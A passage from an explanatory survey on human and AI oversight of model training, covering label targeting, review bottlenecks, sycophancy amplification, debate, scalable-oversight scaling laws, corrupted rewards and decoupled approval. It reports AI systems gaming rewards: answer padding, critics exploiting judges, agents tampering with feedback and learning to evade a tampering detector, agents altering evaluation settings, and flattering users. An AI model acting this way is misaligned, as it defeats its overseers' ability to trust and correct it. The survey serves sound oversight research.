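Here m is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and K measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point chosen without the data. Cao shows that K averages at most m × C plus other terms, so the same capacity appears in both limits.

The upper limit is informative only if K is much smaller than the maximum Cao's result allows. At that maximum, m cancels out and the square root is at least √(C/2), with C in natural units. If C is three bits, or 2.08 natural units, the square root is at least 1.02, but the error can't exceed 1 anyway. Neither limit can be calculated for a real system until someone measures how much reviewers can convey, which Cao leaves to future work.

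### Using scarce labels on the hard cases

Human labels are most informative when they correct mistakes the system would otherwise have made. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such cases. An AI model first predicts which answer in each pair people would prefer and labels the pair accordingly. A reward model trained on those labels then scores both answers. If the chosen answer scores much higher, the label is probably right. If the scores are close or the other answer scores higher, the label is more likely to be wrong.

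The method automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, leaving out many of the uncertain ones. They repeat each human label several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The new reward model identifies another set of doubtful pairs, and the process repeats.

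Xu and colleagues tested this on two existing collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR contains summaries of online posts. They used the original human labels in place of new reviewers. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o alone agreed with the human preference 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. In the running example, 6% of the 20,000 comparisons would be 1,200, or six days of work instead of 100.

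On HH-RLHF, labels on the targeted cases improved accuracy about 16 times as much per label as labels on randomly chosen ones, and on TL;DR about five times as much. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran five rounds with fewer human labels, and repeated them with parts of the method removed.

| Version of the method | HH-RLHF accuracy after five rounds | TL;DR accuracy after five rounds |
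|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels without repetition or removal of doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

All versions started at about 75%. Without human labels, the loop relabelled its data and retrained five times but hardly improved. Human labels barely helped either when the researchers gave them no extra weight and kept the doubtful AI labels in the data. The human labels were correct but had too little influence on what the model learned.

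Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train language models, and an AI judge compared the models' answers with those of a model that had not learned from preferences. On HH-RLHF, the model trained with targeted labels won 58.1% of the comparisons, while one trained on all the human labels won 55.7%. The researchers think their method did better because it removed some inconsistent human labels. A difference of 2.4 points from a single AI judge is weak evidence that less human feedback is better.

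The method can miss an error that the AI makes consistently. If GPT-4o always rates longer summaries higher, the reward model will learn to do the same, and its scores will strongly match the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the pairs that seem most reliable, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. People also need to label random samples to estimate the overall error rate, because hard cases alone would make it look too high. A team with time for 1,200 labels might use 900 on doubtful pairs and 300 on random ones.

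### When human review becomes the bottleneck

Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as AI helps to write it. It explains this with Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit its overall speed. Suppose a change to a program takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If AI reduces the writing time to zero, each change still takes an hour, so the process becomes only five times as fast.

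Code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If the time available for review had stayed the same, people would have an eighth as much time to review each line. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once AI code is as good as theirs, which would free more of their time for reviewing. But once everyone is already reviewing full-time, any further increase in output would again reduce the time they have for each line.

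Anthropic responded by adding an automated reviewer. A version of Claude now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can enter the codebase. The company then tested the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website.

Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool can add to human review, but the test doesn't show that it can replace it. If people catch 90 of every 100 bugs and the tool catches a third of the other ten, together they miss about seven. Without the people, the number missed depends on how many of the 90 the tool would have caught, which Anthropic's analysis of past incidents didn't measure. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the tool raises false alarms, and checking those would take up some of the time it saves.

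Anthropic's engineers correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, even on its hardest tasks. The company says this is because Claude's work has improved, and its other measurements support that explanation. But people who are too busy to look closely would also make fewer corrections. Developers could distinguish between the two explanations by having someone carefully review a random sample of changes that nobody had corrected.

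A shortage of reviewers slows development only if changes have to wait for approval. If people can review 1,000 changes a day and AI systems propose 8,000, requiring human approval will hold back 7,000 a day. Without that requirement, development can continue at full speed, but no person will have checked those 7,000 changes.

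## What goes wrong when models learn from human judgements

People make mistakes even when they have plenty of time to judge a system's work, and training can amplify those mistakes. A reviewer's slight preference for long answers does little harm in a single comparison, but a model trained on thousands of such comparisons may learn that length matters more than accuracy. An experiment from October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the useful lessons in people's votes from the harmful ones.

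### Ten agents and two rounds of votes

In *RSI Arena*, ten leading AI models worked as research agents. Each started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, which could continue a text but not act as an assistant. Each agent had six days to turn it into an assistant, with 1,000 hours of time on GPUs (the chips used to train AI) and $300 for calls to the agent's own underlying model. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the version to submit. Their instructions didn't mention safety.

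All ten produced working assistants. People at an AI conference and online then typed questions, saw two answers without the models' names, and voted for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers discarded votes cast before people had time to read both answers. They also ran 20 benchmarks and, as a reference, included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own assistant made from the same base model.

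Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own model, including the questions, both answers and the votes. It had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve the model. Afterwards, people compared the new versions with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct.

### How the votes became ratings

The researchers turned votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that developers use to train a reward model. If one model's rating is g points higher than another's and their answers have the same style, the predicted chance that it wins is

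1/(1 + 10⁻ᵍᐟ⁴⁰⁰)

A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

Style needs separate treatment because voters tended to choose the longer answer. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long.

The researchers therefore added the differences between the two answers in length, headings, list items and bold text to the formula. They measured each difference as (a − b)/(a + b), so an answer of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 100 counts as 0.5, as does 3,000 against 1,000. They estimated each difference's influence on voters together with the ratings. In the second round, an answer longer by one standard deviation of this measure had about a 60% chance of winning an otherwise even comparison.

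Adjusting ratings for answer length can remove credit for real quality along with bias, because a complete answer usually has to be longer than an incomplete one. It can also hide which model voters preferred overall. In a final set of direct comparisons, NVIDIA Instruct beat the model trained by GPT-6 Astra by 39 votes to 18, although their adjusted ratings were almost equal.

### What changed after the agents saw the votes

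Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct in the adjusted ratings, and the median change across all ten was 28 points. The table shows five of them. Benchmark progress is 0 for the base model and 100 for NVIDIA Instruct. The harmful-compliance score, from the StrongREJECT test, is higher when a model gives more useful help with harmful requests.

| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating against NVIDIA Instruct | Median answer length (tokens) | Change in benchmark progress | Harmful-compliance score |
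|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 61 → 508 | +4 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 326 → 322 | +1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | 342 → 460 | −18 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 519 → 305 | +11 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 335 → 322 | +4 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

DeepSeek's model had often given very short answers, which people had voted against. Its predicted chance of beating NVIDIA Instruct with an answer of the same style rose from 23% to 45%. Step's model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so length doesn't explain every gain.

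The agents drew different lessons from the votes. Some found incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition, and tried to fix them. One decided that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its model's standing instructions and training answers to make the model write more. Another used a reward model to choose between versions. By the agent's own measurements, that reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length alone. GPT-6 Astra instead used its comparisons to find faults and wrote 76 corrected answers for its model to learn from. The model's answers became about 40% shorter, and the model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct.

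Gains with voters had no clear relation to gains on benchmarks (correlation −0.19). With only ten models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed.

MiniMax's model became more popular and also much more willing to help with harmful requests. It can't have learned this from the votes, because the agent trained it on the model's own answers to public questions, not on the voters' comparisons. But the change couldn't be detected from the model's higher rating.

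That agent's 68-point gain also weakens the case that the votes caused the other gains. All ten agents had extra time and computing power, and no group had these without the votes. Each agent also ran only once.

The reference model, NVIDIA Instruct, adds more uncertainty. It joined the first round late, and the 95% interval for its rating ran from 990 to 1,200. If that rating was 30 points too high, the median gain of 28 points would disappear, because the same error affects all ten comparisons. Even if the gain is real, it is modest. Gaining 28 points would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 54%.

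The experiment also covers only part of a self-improvement loop, because the agents trained a separate, smaller model that did none of the research in the next round.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Several things besides length can make an answer look better than it is. People notice fewer errors in confident answers, according to earlier research cited in *RSI Arena*, and they often favour flattery. A model that learns from their choices may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

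*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training on human judgements can make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training. Suppose also that raters have a mild bias, and choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user 60% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement higher than correction by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

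In the ideal case, reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies the probability of each answer by eᵝʳ and rescales the results so they add up to one. Here r is the reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers over staying close to the original model.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
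| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training amplifies a bias already present in the raters' choices. If raters had chosen the correction 60% of the time, the strongest setting in the table would have reduced agreement to below 1%.

The average reward can also be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 36%, because training strongly favours the few agreeing answers that score 5.

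Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured answers that agreed with the user, and that this changed the trained models' behaviour in every setting they tested. They propose subtracting just enough reward from these answers to stop them from becoming more common. In the table's example, the penalty would be 0.41 points. Developers can use this method only for a bias they know about and can detect in an answer.

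Collecting more votes won't remove a bias that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters working under the same conditions may make the same errors, so checking whether they agree won't expose them. If 1,000 raters all have the 60% preference for agreement, combining their votes only measures that preference more precisely.

Reward-model over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving its score after its real performance has stopped improving. Leo Gao and co-workers described scaling laws for it in 2022. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and co-workers showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong. A reviewer may then approve more answers even though the answers haven't improved.

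Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured over-optimisation on mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right. The model's accuracy improved at first, but later fell while the judge's approval kept rising. They could detect the fall only because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. On a task without one, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

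### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

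The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ, for example when someone enjoys praise for a bad business plan but regrets it after losing their savings.

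The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts raised concerns before the release about how the model communicated. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its usual evaluations and small user trials showed no problem. It relied on those results and released the model despite the experts' concerns.

Human feedback helped cause the error and could also have prevented it. When quick ratings from users conflict with careful warnings from experts, developers have to decide which should count.

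### How AI could help people judge difficult work

Better instructions may help raters ignore length or flattery, but they don't help raters who can't understand the work they're judging. Researchers hope to solve this with AI-assisted review, in which AI helps people find what matters but people still make the decision.

With critiques, one model produces the work and another looks for faults in it. If the programming assistant writes 500 lines of code, a critic might report that line 212 rounds 2.5 down and suggest an input that shows the mistake. The reviewer runs that input, sees the wrong result and rejects the code, without having to find the fault alone.

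Using models to criticise work for human judges helps only if checking a criticism is easier than discovering it. Critics also invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier research in which larger models became better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. So more capable models don't automatically make review easier.

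In a debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions, replying to each other over several turns, and a person decides which is right. If one model claims that a program handles every date correctly, its opponent can point out that the program wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The first model must answer that objection, and the person has to judge only that part of the program. If developers reward the models for winning, each has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

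Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones. A dishonest model might make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't show the human judge where it fails. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that reduce this risk, but judges may still prefer the more persuasive side.

Weak-to-strong training, which the Claude agents described earlier were trying to improve, assumes that the supervisor will make mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) explains that the method aims to make models perform well even on tasks that people can't supervise reliably, rather than to improve human supervision. A weaker supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Developers hope the stronger model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's errors.

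Suppose a supervisor labels 20% of programs wrongly at random. A strong model that already understands programming may learn that most of the labels depend on whether the code works, and then judge new programs better than the supervisor does. But if the supervisor approves every program with long comments, even broken ones, the model may learn that rule too. More training on the same labels could make it follow the rule more closely.

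### What happens when people get AI help

The best experiments with people show limited benefits that depend heavily on what the reviewer sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people working without its help.

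People were still more accurate on 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, about 69 more correct labels than the AI achieved alone.

Practice may explain part of the last gain, because people from earlier experiments could take part again. In groups that worked during the same period, the search results and quotations raised the average person's accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

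Showing people only search results and quotations was more useful than also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help.

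Once the raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped. The AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. They had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

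Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Participants could have achieved much of this improvement by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the chatbot. That strategy requires no ability to find faults in the model's reasoning, and it helps only while people can answer questions that the model gets wrong.

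*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with 507 human judgements, reports a clearer benefit from debate. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar topic, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

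The debate group's improvement looks larger than it was because the group started with low accuracy. The researchers had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and guessing at random after the debate would have raised the group's accuracy to 50%. The reported percentages match a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right at the end. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%, so this group alone doesn't show that people do better than chance after a debate.

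Other results from the study are more convincing. Combining people's votes and giving more weight to confident voters raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a larger pool of participants, 61% were right after reading a debate, as were 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. Letting people discuss their answers afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

AI judges responded less consistently to debate, so a method that helps human judges may not help an AI that replaces them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

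### When weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge, testing five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judges in these pairs approved fewer wrong solutions.

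Debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at recognising errors, and the judge did less checking after hearing the critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

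Kenton and colleagues used debate during training, so the model could learn to mislead the judge. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and rewarded it as a critic when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when they trained directly on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

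The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge also favored length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, although some honest objections need more space.

How far such supervision can extend depends on how fast the overseer and the system it oversees each improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an AI overseer and an AI trying to defeat it. They rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points higher.

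| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time. The players were also AI models that the researchers told to act as opponents, so the figures don't show how well people would supervise a real system.

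These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able. An overseer facing a system with 400 more points of general ability then wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate system, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate systems, all four steps succeed 52% of the time.

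If the overseer has no such advantage, adding steps lowers its chance of success, from 9% when it supervises the stronger system directly to 6% with one intermediate system. A long chain therefore can't help on a task where deception is easier than detection, and it may fail sooner if the AI systems share the same errors.

### When an assisted verdict is still a human correction

If people make the final decision in such a chain, their approval may only repeat what the AI told them. Measuring their accuracy won't show whether this is happening. Suppose an AI reviewer is right about 900 of 1,000 proposed changes, and a person without help would be right about 800. A person who copies every recommendation will be right about 900, which is more accurate than judging alone, but will correct none of the AI's 100 mistakes.

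How often people overrule an AI doesn't show whether they improve its results. If the AI gets 900 answers right, a reviewer who overrules it 100 times might correct 60 errors and introduce 40, which raises the total to 920. Another might correct 30 and introduce 70, which lowers it to 860. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing assisted people with a policy of always accepting the model's answer, as well as with people who had no help.

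Carro and colleagues recorded people's opinions before and after they saw an AI's advice. This method shows whether the advice changed someone's mind, but not whether they changed it for a good reason. A reviewer should change their mind when the AI points out a real error, so the most informative cases are those where the advice is wrong.

Developers could test whether reviewers judge programs for themselves or defer to the AI's advice. They could give reviewers the same program with different advice, some of it false, and then the same advice with different programs, some of which contain a hidden fault. If the verdicts follow the advice whatever the program does, the AI is effectively making the decision. If reviewers reject the false advice and notice the faults, they are still exercising judgement, even if they usually agree with the AI.

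Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence when they have had the same help. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them reach a fairer verdict, or it may have drawn them all towards one opinion. Asking reviewers to rate the paper before they see the critique would at least preserve any initial disagreement.

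A person can also exercise a right to decide without adding new information. If people approved an AI system's goal after hearing the system's advice, their approval would authorize the goal, but developers couldn't count it as independent evidence that the advice was right.

Finally, human feedback can correct a system only if changing the verdicts changes the system, which didn't happen in Xu and colleagues' experiment when the human labels had too little weight. Developers can test for this by training one copy of a model on the real verdicts and another on the same verdicts shuffled randomly among the answers. In *RSI Arena*, some agents could have received shuffled votes and others no votes, with the same three days and computing budget. If their models had improved just as much, the gains would have come from the extra time rather than from human correction.

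## How to keep the correction channel independent and binding

A correction channel has to be independent of the system it corrects. If the system has influenced a verdict, that verdict can't correct it, even if it leads to changes. For example, an assistant that edits its own test logs may win approval that has nothing to do with the quality of its work. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers in July 2026. The channel also has to be binding, so that developers can't carry on as before when a verdict is inconvenient.

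### Why an agent can't learn the truth from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states, or situations. Each state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be wrong. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

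The robot can't tell from its readings that the shower is the problem. The shower may be the best place to be, and the low reading for baking cakes may be the mistake. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the sensor errors change so that the agent gets the same readings. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Without some assumption about which errors are possible, no strategy can guarantee a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst strategy.

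An agent can still choose badly even if it knows that its readings may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues also analyse an agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. In a case they construct with ten suspect states, of which at most two are corrupt, this agent can settle permanently in a state worth 0.1 when another is worth 1.

Learning becomes possible again if the agent can get feedback about one state while it is in another. Suppose the programming assistant works in two workspaces, each with a tool that reports whether work is good or bad, and at most one tool is broken. In the ordinary arrangement, each tool reports only on its own workspace. Tool 1 reports that the work in workspace 1 is bad, and tool 2 reports that the work in workspace 2 is good. In the other arrangement, each tool reports on both workspaces, and both report that the work in workspace 1 is bad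 and the work in workspace 2 is good.

| Possible truth | Tools that must be broken if each reports on its own workspace | Tools that must be broken if each reports on both |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace 1 bad, workspace 2 good | None | None |
| Both bad | Tool 2 | Both |
| Both good | Tool 1 | Both |
| Workspace 1 good, workspace 2 bad | Both | Both |

Because at most one tool is broken, the ordinary arrangement leaves three possible truths, while the other leaves only one.

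If the two tools disagreed, the assistant would know that one was broken but not which one. A third tool would settle the disagreement by majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it gets reports of each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt. If up to ten states might be corrupt, it needs reports from 21. The guarantee fails if all the reports can be wrong in the same way, because a majority vote would then confirm the error.

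When no outside report is available, it can help a little if the agent doesn't always choose the highest-scoring solution. Suppose 5 of 1,000 possible solutions have false scores that put them at the top. An agent that always takes the highest score will choose one of these five, while one that picks at random from the top 100 will do so only 5% of the time. Picking at random also gives up some real quality.

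Everitt and colleagues consider two sources of feedback safest, namely stories, which describe situations other than the agent's own, and occasional careful human evaluations of a situation. For a self-improvement loop, this suggests that people should sometimes judge the successor B on computers that neither B nor its predecessor can alter. These judgements can show whether the routine scores are trustworthy.

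### Judging a different action from the one taken

Developers may not be able to collect feedback somewhere the system can't affect. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a way to learn from feedback even when the agent can tamper with all of it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely, depending on the score.

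Suppose the assistant can either write code, which the supervisor scores 1, or tamper with the scoring system, which the supervisor scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to the supervisor's next score. The assistant currently chooses each action half the time.

| Arrangement | Average score recorded for writing code | Average score recorded for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering has no effect | 1 | 0 |
| Supervisor scores the action taken | 1 | 10 |
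| Supervisor scores a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the last arrangement, the assistant still tampers half the time at first, but the tampering raises both averages by 5. Writing code keeps its one-point lead, so training makes tampering rarer. Scoring each action before the assistant carries it out would give the same protection, but the assistant would have to wait for every score, whereas decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later.

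Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change that feedback by pushing the blocks. They counted how often it did this in each run of the task and measured the true reward separately.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
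| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that about 6% tampering happens by accident. Most of the improvement came from approval itself. The supervisor's scores already account for an action's later consequences, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for chances to tamper. It still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed most of that. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

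The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Developers who test a monitor only on systems that weren't trained against it may be too confident in it.

The guarantee behind decoupled approval depends on tampering shifting all scores equally. If tampering added 10 only when the supervisor was scoring tampering, the averages would be 5 for tampering and 1 for writing code, and training would favour tampering. An assistant could have this effect by persuading its reviewers that hidden errors are harmless, because they would then approve of hidden errors whatever it had just done. The experiment couldn't test this because its supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards, not a human. Separating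 the judged action from the one taken protects the scores, but developers also need reviewers whom the system hasn't influenced.

### When a second judge adds little

A second judge is another common protection. If an AI judge misses 10% of faults and a second judge with the same record makes independent mistakes, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

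0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Correlation between the judges' misses | Faults that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Adding more judges won't help with faults that none of them can detect. Suppose 3% of faults are invisible to every AI judge, and each judge independently misses about 7% of the rest, or about 10% overall. Two judges together would miss about 3.5%, and a hundred would still miss 3%.

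How often two judges agree is a poor measure of how similar they are. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions even if their mistakes are independent, because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that corrects for this chance agreement and compares the models' mistakes. It finds that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

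That trend could cancel out the benefit of better judges. Suppose two judges each improve from missing 10% of faults to missing 5%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of faults that both judges miss then rises from 2.8% to 3.1%. These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic because Zenil and colleagues found correlations between language models, even across model families.

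The problem is particularly serious for a self-improvement loop, because A, B and the judge may all come from the same base model. The judge would then tend to favour B because B resembles it, and to share many of B's blind spots.

A less accurate reviewer with different blind spots can be more valuable than another good AI judge. If the first AI judge misses 10% of faults, adding a person who misses 30%, independently of that judge, leaves 3% of faults missed by both. Adding a second AI judge that also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first judge's, leaves 3.7% missed by both.

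However, people aren't automatically independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making AI safe and examines which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

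In their analysis, five conditions could defeat human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training alike:

- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- A model starts hiding its real aims early in training.
- Training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging the work is about as hard as doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but differently elsewhere.

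In methods that use AI feedback, the AI systems might also collude, so developers who combine human and AI feedback may get less extra protection than they expect. Dung and Mai think debate and methods that alter a model's internal representations would complement each other better, though both could still fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over. Their comparison is based on theory rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory.

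A person who reads only the same tidy report as the AI judge will probably miss the same omission too.

### Four places for human judgement

People can judge single outputs, each update, the evaluator or the objective. The estimates of review time below assume that a reviewer gives 200 verdicts a day and that A has written 40,000 exercises for B.

| What people judge | Approximate cost | What they can catch | What they can miss |
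|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | 200 reviewer-days for every exercise | Visible faults in an exercise, including rare ones | Patterns across exercises, and effects that appear only after training |
| Each update | 1.5 reviewer-days for 300 of B's answers | Common new faults and lost abilities | Rare faults, and slow decline if they compare B only with A |
| The evaluator | 1.5 reviewer-days for 300 of its verdicts, repeated when the system changes | Biases that affect thousands of outputs | Biases they share, and failures on new kinds of output |
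| The objective | Weeks of discussion with users, perhaps once a year | Goals that are outdated or leave something out | Whether the system actually pursues the goal |

Suppose the evaluator slightly prefers long explanations. Someone who reads single exercises may see nothing wrong, because each explanation is only a little too long. Someone who compares B with A may notice that B writes more, but not know why. A reviewer of the evaluator can add empty sentences to 100 explanations, see the scores rise and identify the cause. Whether users prefer short explanations is a question about the objective.

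Judging the evaluator often gives the most correction for the time spent, because one repair affects every later output. But people still have to judge some outputs themselves, because that is the only way to check a learned evaluator.

The objective needs attention least often, but the people who review it depend most on what others tell them. If they see only rising scores, they have no reason to change the objective. They also need to see complaints from users and surprising examples from the people who review outputs.

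### Two systems that require human approval

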